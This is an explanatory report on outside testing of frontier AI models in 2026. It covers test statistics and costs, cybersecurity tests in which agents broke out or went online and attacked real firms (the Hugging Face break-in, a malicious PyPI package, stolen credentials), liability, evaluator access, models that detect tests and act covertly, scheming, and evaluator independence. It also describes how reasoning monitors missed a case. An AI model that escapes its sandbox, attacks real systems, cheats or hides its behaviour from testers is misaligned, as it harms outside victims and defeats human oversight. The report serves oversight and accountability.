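These sums assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a model has a separate safeguard for each of 1,000 harmful tasks, and ten of the safeguards never work while the other 990 always do. The average attack success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one task at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding, because every attempt meets the same safeguard. An attacker who tries 100 different tasks has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Vendors should therefore report how many different attacks and targets they tried, as well as the total number of attempts.

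The result also depends on the attackers' skill, so it helps to measure how much effort the first successful attack took. Kahn reported that in the first Arena contest, in 2024, contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. Skilled contestants could still usually break those models within about a day, so a buyer who checked only whether each model eventually failed would have missed a large difference in how hard the models were to break.

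### Why testing is getting more expensive

Much of the rising cost comes from tests that have become too easy. If two models score 95% and 96%, the developer can't learn much from the test about which is more dangerous. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that such high scores could also mean companies were training on the benchmark. Cisco built its own test for its security models because it had no better way to measure them.

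A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. For a test with 20 flaws, that information alone would cost $1 million to $2 million.

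Using recently published flaws, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, is cheaper, but the developer has to keep replacing them as they enter newer models' training data. Unpublished flaws also raise an ethical problem. Reporting a flaw to the software's maker will eventually make the test out of date, but keeping it secret leaves the software's users exposed. Canal said that one leading developer dismissed the problem, suggesting that its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. That would save the purchase price, but the model could end up acting unchecked on real systems.

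Computing bills are rising too, because agents work for much longer than chatbots. Suppose a vendor runs 3,000 simulations of ten hours each, at an invented price of $5 an hour. Testing one model would cost $150,000, and testing an older one for comparison would bring the total to $300,000. To finish all 60,000 hours within 72 hours, the vendor would have to run more than 800 agents at once. Setting a limit on the failure rate that is ten times lower would take ten times as many runs without a failure, and so cost ten times as much.

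Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models also cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Testers therefore have to check how a model got its score and consider whether it would behave differently outside the test, which takes more work than scoring alone.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models took harmful actions outside their test environments during cybersecurity tests. Three organisations ran these environments, and the models got online in three different ways.

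| Who ran the environment | Whose models were involved | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | They exploited an unknown software flaw |
| Irregular | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google | A misconfiguration left the connection open |
| UK AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AISI gave them access on purpose |

The Hugging Face break-in happened in an OpenAI environment that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI's technical report describes several missed warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test that was misusing the server, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the server unavailable. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator-level control. It fixed the weaknesses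 it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents began using another unknown flaw in the server to get online. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test, found login credentials that its users had exposed, and broke in between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

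The models in Irregular's tests could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. In one exercise, Irregular had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

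In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In a third exercise, an unreleased Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

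OpenAI (2026) and Meta also disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin concluded that the events were largely a failure at one supplier rather than four developers independently losing control of their models.

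This is right about the open connection, but the models' behaviour also mattered. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It revised that view in September after finding a fourth case, from January. It now thought its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favouring explanations that let them continue. When Anthropic recreated the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, a large improvement but still a high rate for breaking into somebody else's systems.

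UK AISI deliberately gave the agents in its tests internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reported that UK AISI had identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. That model registered accounts with outside services and used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. UK AISI had named the networks the agents could attack but had not explicitly told them how they could use the internet. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

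Irregular's monitoring did not catch its own problem. Anthropic had to look through 141,006 test runs in its own records to find the cases. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. This shows a risk of sharing a vendor, since one fault affected four competing developers.

Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. It argues that incidents are hard to detect because models in a hacking test are supposed to act suspiciously. At one in 10,000, though, a vendor that runs 10,000 simulations has a 63% chance of at least one incident. Monitoring should also have been easier in tests that were meant to be sealed, because any internet connection would have been a fault and a monitor wouldn't have had to decide whether the model was attacking the right target.

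Irregular's report drew criticism from security experts. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that it contained "a lot of marketing spin" and nothing an outsider could check. The report did not give the number of incidents, for example. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular had earlier declined to tell Martin (2026) whether other customers were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

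### Who is liable

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in concerns a test that OpenAI ran itself, so no outside vendor could share the blame. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in a California court on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI violated the state's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California also sued OpenAI in November, and the company replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

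The nonprofit's complaint relies on a California law, in effect since January, that bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law could also cover red-teaming vendors, because a company that runs a developer's model in its own environment might count as having "used" it.

A claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open, which might help both against a claim that they knowingly broke into a system. It would help less against a claim of negligence, where a court would ask whether they had taken reasonable care and could find fault with both. Irregular ran the environment and chose the company name that matched a real one. Anthropic provided the instructions that wrongly ruled out internet access and did not limit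 where Claude could search. Anthropic also says that both companies could have checked the connection and reviewed the records more thoroughly.

No court has settled these questions. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains uncertain. In August, Irregular and three of its customers did not answer when Martin asked whether the affected organisations were considering legal action.

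A contract can decide which company ultimately pays, but it can't take away a victim's right to sue. Suppose a vendor earns $500,000 from a test that causes $20 million of damage. Even if the vendor promised to cover the developer's losses, it may be unable to pay. Developers may therefore ask vendors to carry insurance, which would raise prices and make it harder for small firms to compete.

### New conditions for testers

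Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents, and resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices:

- Keep the test offline by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
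- Make sure that the exercise has a solution, since a model with an impossible task may look for one elsewhere.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and stop the run if it goes out of scope.

Monitoring a model's actions as well as its reasoning is important. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, but they missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

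The US government published similar advice in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends strict limits on network access and tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security. It also recommends red-teaming the controls themselves, which could create more work for vendors.

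These precautions will make tests slower and more expensive, and some may make them less realistic. Irregular argues that certain tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that Irregular had nevertheless cut off internet access for all the models it tested until it had a new way to contain them. Anthropic still allows exceptions. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted scope.

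## What independent evaluators can see and publish

Most independent evaluators test a new model from outside the developer, often for only a few days before its release. Some have recently begun to work inside, where they can question staff and read confidential records. This lets them judge the company as well as its models, but the developer can still remove much of their evidence before they publish.

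### Degrees of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has.

An evaluator with no access before release has to test the same product that customers use. This protects the developer's secrets, but the safeguards may hide what the model can do, and limits on use may keep the evaluator from running enough tests. The evaluator also can't find out that a model is dangerous until it is already on the market.

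An evaluator with black-box access can send requests to an unreleased model and read the answers, but can't examine the calculations that produce them. This is enough to search for jailbreaks. If the developer also supplies a version without safeguards, the evaluator can estimate how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

Some evaluators can also read the model's chain of thought, which helps them tell whether a model can't do a task or is holding back. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating.

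Grey-box access also gives evaluators some of the model's internal data, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word is. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer to a question. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could see the 0.1% chance after asking once.

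White-box access covers everything inside the model. The evaluator can study its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and train it further (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can reveal whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only stopped the model from showing it.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these degrees with different amounts of information. The table adds embedded access to their scheme, along with examples of questions that each level can help answer.

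| Level | What the evaluator gets | Questions it can help answer | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Can a user get dangerous answers out of the model? | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | How likely is a rare dangerous answer? Did the developer's own tests miss something? | Models that are much more capable than the last |
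| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Is the model hiding an ability, or behaving well because it recognises a test? | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |
| Embedded | Internal records and conversations with staff | Does the company keep its safety commitments? How does it use AI in its own research? | Assessing the company as well as a model |

The researchers believe that their three levels of access match three phrases in the European Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a developer could offer the lowest level and correctly call it best practice.

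Information from the developer can matter as much as access to the model. An evaluator who knows which tests the developer ran can look for gaps in them, and one who knows how the safeguards work can attack their weakest points. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" from METR for GPT-5 made METR more confident that its own results weren't misleading. Evaluators often can't verify such answers, though, so some of that confidence depends on trusting the developer.

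Evaluators of AI agents also need to know about the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who tests the model alone may therefore underestimate what the product can do.

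Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and some of its design. A malicious one could use a version without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several developers may carry knowledge from one to another, as data vendors can. Evaluators also get hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

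Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. A developer can also let evaluators run experiments on a model's internals through a controlled interface, without giving them a copy of the model. These measures take staff time, which is usually scarce just before a release.

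### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in May 2026 that black-box tests were becoming unreliable. The problem is evaluation awareness, meaning a model can tell a test from real use and may behave better when tested. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives several pieces of evidence.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was in a test, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because o3 behaved better when it considered whether it was being tested, an ordinary test would have made it look safer than it was. The size of the difference is less certain, because a model may react oddly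 to reasoning edited by someone else.

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model mentioned it. Later, using a tool that translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. These methods may make mistakes, but an evaluator who could read only the chain of thought could not have found these cases.

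Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have at least the model's raw chain of thought and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and permission to fine-tune the model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness, so that a model would behave more as if the situation were real, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo recommends that developers with such a technique let outside evaluators use it. More generally, it thinks outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers have, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

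Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from better access. Its argument is still strong, because the best evidence that models hide their awareness comes from experiments that outsiders with black-box access could not have run. Nobody would have to rewrite an equal-access rule whenever researchers invent a new technique. But on its own, the rule would let a developer keep outsiders from using a technique by not using it either, which is a good reason to have Apollo's minimum list as well.

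### Days instead of weeks

A well-designed test is of limited use if the evaluator has no time to run it. Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting days with a new model, down from weeks. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix errors and check whether surprising results recur.

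Shared connections make the problem worse. Suppose an evaluator wants 3,000 agent runs without a failure, which would rule out a failure rate above about 0.1%. If each run takes 100 requests, the evaluator needs 300,000 requests. Four teams equally share a connection that allows 100,000 requests a day, so the work takes 12 days. If the release is five days away, the evaluator can finish only 1,250 runs. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.24%. These figures are invented, but real evaluators face the same trade-off between finishing before a release and ruling out rare failures.

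Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, said both problems arise because developers give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. An evaluator that complains about a short deadline may get no access to the next model.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks outside testing should start during training because a capable misaligned model could already cause harm then or in internal tests, so release is no longer the most important point to stop it. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing its models, which supports his view. Testing during training would also relieve some of the pressure before a launch, but evaluators would need to work inside the company for longer.

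### METR's pilot with four developers

In February and March 2026, METR tried assessing how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally, without tying the work to any particular release. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how the company used and supervised them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the results.

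METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked for means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. An evaluator with access only to a public model could not have made this assessment, because it depends on what agents are allowed to do inside a company and who is watching them.

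The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements that had required METR to submit some reports for approval. But the pilot gave them other ways to influence the result:

- A company could leave without anyone announcing it, at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.
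- Companies could redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR pointed this out only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR also acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stood by its conclusions. Its candour makes the report more credible, but readers can't learn from it which of the four companies is safest.

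### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that each developer follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and the processes that train them are aligned. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not its competitors did.

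The first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the partnership includes red teaming, tests of safeguards and assessments of alignment, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Embedded evaluators are to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to employees. Anthropic admitted that many details were undecided. There were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no established way to pay for them.

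Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October and announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. The six-member METR team has company equipment and workspace, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

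Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in categories they agreed in advance. Anthropic's examples, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported, are customer data, privileged legal material and information about its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

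These terms are better for METR than a right of approval, which would let a developer block a whole report. A developer that can only redact has to allow the conclusion to be published and risks a public complaint about what is missing. The main weakness is that Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of the categories. METR can say it disagrees, but readers will have no way to judge who is right.

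Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that supervisors place inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal powers, however, and a bank can't remove them. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the access, funding and independence of embedded evaluators.

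The documented arrangements at OpenAI and Google are mostly for single projects. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, and METR later published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. Google took part in METR's pilot and has given METR access to models. Both companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by the end of December.

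Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed a report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows what an evaluator can learn with so much access, and how little of it may reach the public. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because if AI helps build better AI, progress could outpace safety work or governments.

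Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

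METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The finding applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, and METR was unsure how far it carries over to broader real-world abilities. Some news coverage was less careful. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

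The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score grew before and after October 2025.

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
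| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

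METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%. If progress is twice as fast, then on a simple reading AI adds 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers reported early signs that this might come soon.

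Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and research bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since faster AI progress could increase the risk METR was studying.

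The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An expert who saw the same records might have estimated 1.5. The public figures alone are consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so readers who accept METR's figure of about two are partly relying on its judgment of evidence they can't see.

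METR was able to disclose this problem. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it shared its highest-level conclusions freely. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check was to cover how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A developer can therefore limit an assessment by changing its scope as well as by redacting the report. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

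Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. The terms it announced in October are much narrower, allowing redactions only in certain categories, so the heavy redactions here don't show how those terms will work. The new terms might lead to fuller reports, but Anthropic could still withhold some of the same evidence because it would decide what falls within a protected category.

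Redactions don't always matter much. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cut five passages from the report, and METR thought that publishing any of them would have harmed the company without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about part of one passage.

### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

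Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports arguing that the dangers from its models are acceptable, and METR has reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without the redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

METR's reviews have sometimes been critical. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it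 could automate all of it.

The next dispute concerned Anthropic's automated-research threshold, which applies when the company sees or expects progress at double the normal rate. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

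The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so it would be silly to treat one as safe and the other as dangerous. But a reader of the public report would reasonably have thought Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. METR could make this criticism only because it had seen both versions of the report.

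METR published this review on 5 November, with its assessment of Anthropic's research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended version of its filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. METR's criticism was about July's models, so Anthropic had not necessarily accepted it. The timing doesn't show whether METR's review influenced the decision, since Anthropic may already have been reconsidering the question.

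### What evaluators have changed

Anthropic says outside evaluators contribute to its launch decisions, but a particular change can rarely be traced to a particular evaluator. The clearest case is OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in it, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny.

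In October 2025, METR, one of the outside assessors that had reviewed OpenAI's retraining tests of its gpt-oss models, also published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. The recommendations were about how OpenAI tested the models, and this doesn't show that they changed OpenAI's decision about releasing them.

Apollo gave a much blunter warning in 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version instead and said it believed this version would have done better in a new test. Apollo did not test the later version, so it did not confirm that the problem was gone.

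Anthropic launched Fable 5 even though UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of it. The model was suspended in June because the US government acted on a different discovery, made by researchers at Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic.

None of these cases shows an independent evaluator stopping or delaying the release of a finished model. Evaluators may have more influence than this suggests. A developer that expects an outside test may fix obvious problems first, and one that receives a worrying draft report may change its model without telling anyone why. This influence is hard to detect, but developers could make it visible by publishing every recommendation, including those they rejected, and what they did in response.

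## Who pays the evaluator, and what payment does to findings

Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. Accenture may receive less than that in fees, because the investment may include hiring, training and software. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said when it announced the agreement on 18 September 2026 that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying Accenture itself.

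### Two kinds of independence

Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the consultancy and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture sells services built on Claude, including Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform the two companies launched together. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc notes.

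If Accenture reported that Claude was dangerous, it would be criticising a product that its consultants recommend to clients. Accenture also uses Claude heavily, which gives it a reason to look for flaws that would harm its own work. But a company that both uses and sells a product may prefer to report a flaw privately.

On the day of the announcement, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they assess. It also rules out ownership or governance by a developer and any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business.

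Anthropic's test, published a month later, is easier to pass because it covers only shareholdings and dependence on the developer. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even a fee of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its sales. The Forum's condition is better here, because an evaluator can be far too big to depend on a customer and still have a product line that bad news about that customer would hurt.

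METR takes no money from AI companies. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept gifts made "at the direction of" frontier developers' employees, so an employee can't get around the ban by asking someone else to give.

METR used to be less strict. In *Quick takes*, an earlier forum post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. Barnes listed such donations among METR's conflicting incentives, along with the free model access that developers provide. METR no longer accepts such donations but still receives free access. It uses that access for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it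 would face a large bill if developers withdrew it.

METR's policy leaves it with much less money. METR sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest about 40 times that amount every year. Barnes said fundraising limited METR's recruitment because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

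### The price of a harsh report

Payment could influence what an evaluator reports. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has a $10 million contract with a developer and finds a serious problem. If reporting it bluntly carries a 30% chance of losing the contract, the expected cost of a blunt report is 30% × $10 million = $3 million.

If the evaluator instead writes a softer report, there is a 5% chance that somebody later discovers this and the evaluator loses $20 million in fines and lost business. The expected cost is 5% × $20 million = $1 million, so the evaluator is $2 million better off writing the softer report.

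If a regulator assigns evaluators to developers and pays the evaluators from a common fund, the developer can no longer take the contract away. A harsh report then costs the evaluator nothing, while a soft report still has an expected cost of $1 million, so honesty becomes cheaper.

Assignment doesn't remove every conflict. Suppose the evaluator also earns $50 million a year from services built on the developer's model. A harsh report that cut those earnings by a tenth for one year would cost the evaluator $5 million, no matter who made the assignment.

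| Arrangement | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a soft report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $3 million | $1 million | Soft |
| Third party assigns and pays | Nothing | $1 million | Harsh |
| Third party assigns and pays, but evaluator sells related services | $5 million | $1 million | Soft |

The other way to encourage honesty is to make a soft report more costly. If the developer still chose the evaluator, the chance of discovery would have to rise from 5% to more than 15%, or the penalty from $20 million to more than $60 million. Repeating some evaluations with a second team would raise the chance of discovery.

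These incentives can matter even when evaluators are honest. Test results are often open to interpretation, and an evaluator that hopes for more work may choose the milder reading each time without noticing. An evaluator loses more from a harsh report if the developer is one of its few customers. An unpaid evaluator such as METR has no contract to lose, but it can lose its access to the next model. However, many evaluators care about more than money, and some chose this work because they fear what AI could do.

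### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on assigning and paying auditors differently comes from factories in India. Gujarat, an industrial state in the west of the country, requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. Each plant used to choose its auditor and pay it directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and, for two years, changed the rules for a randomly chosen half:

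- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants, to check the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard.

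Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests the difference came mostly from incentives, not from the experiment happening to pick more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Managers apparently saw little reason to spend money on pollution control while they could get a clean report without it.

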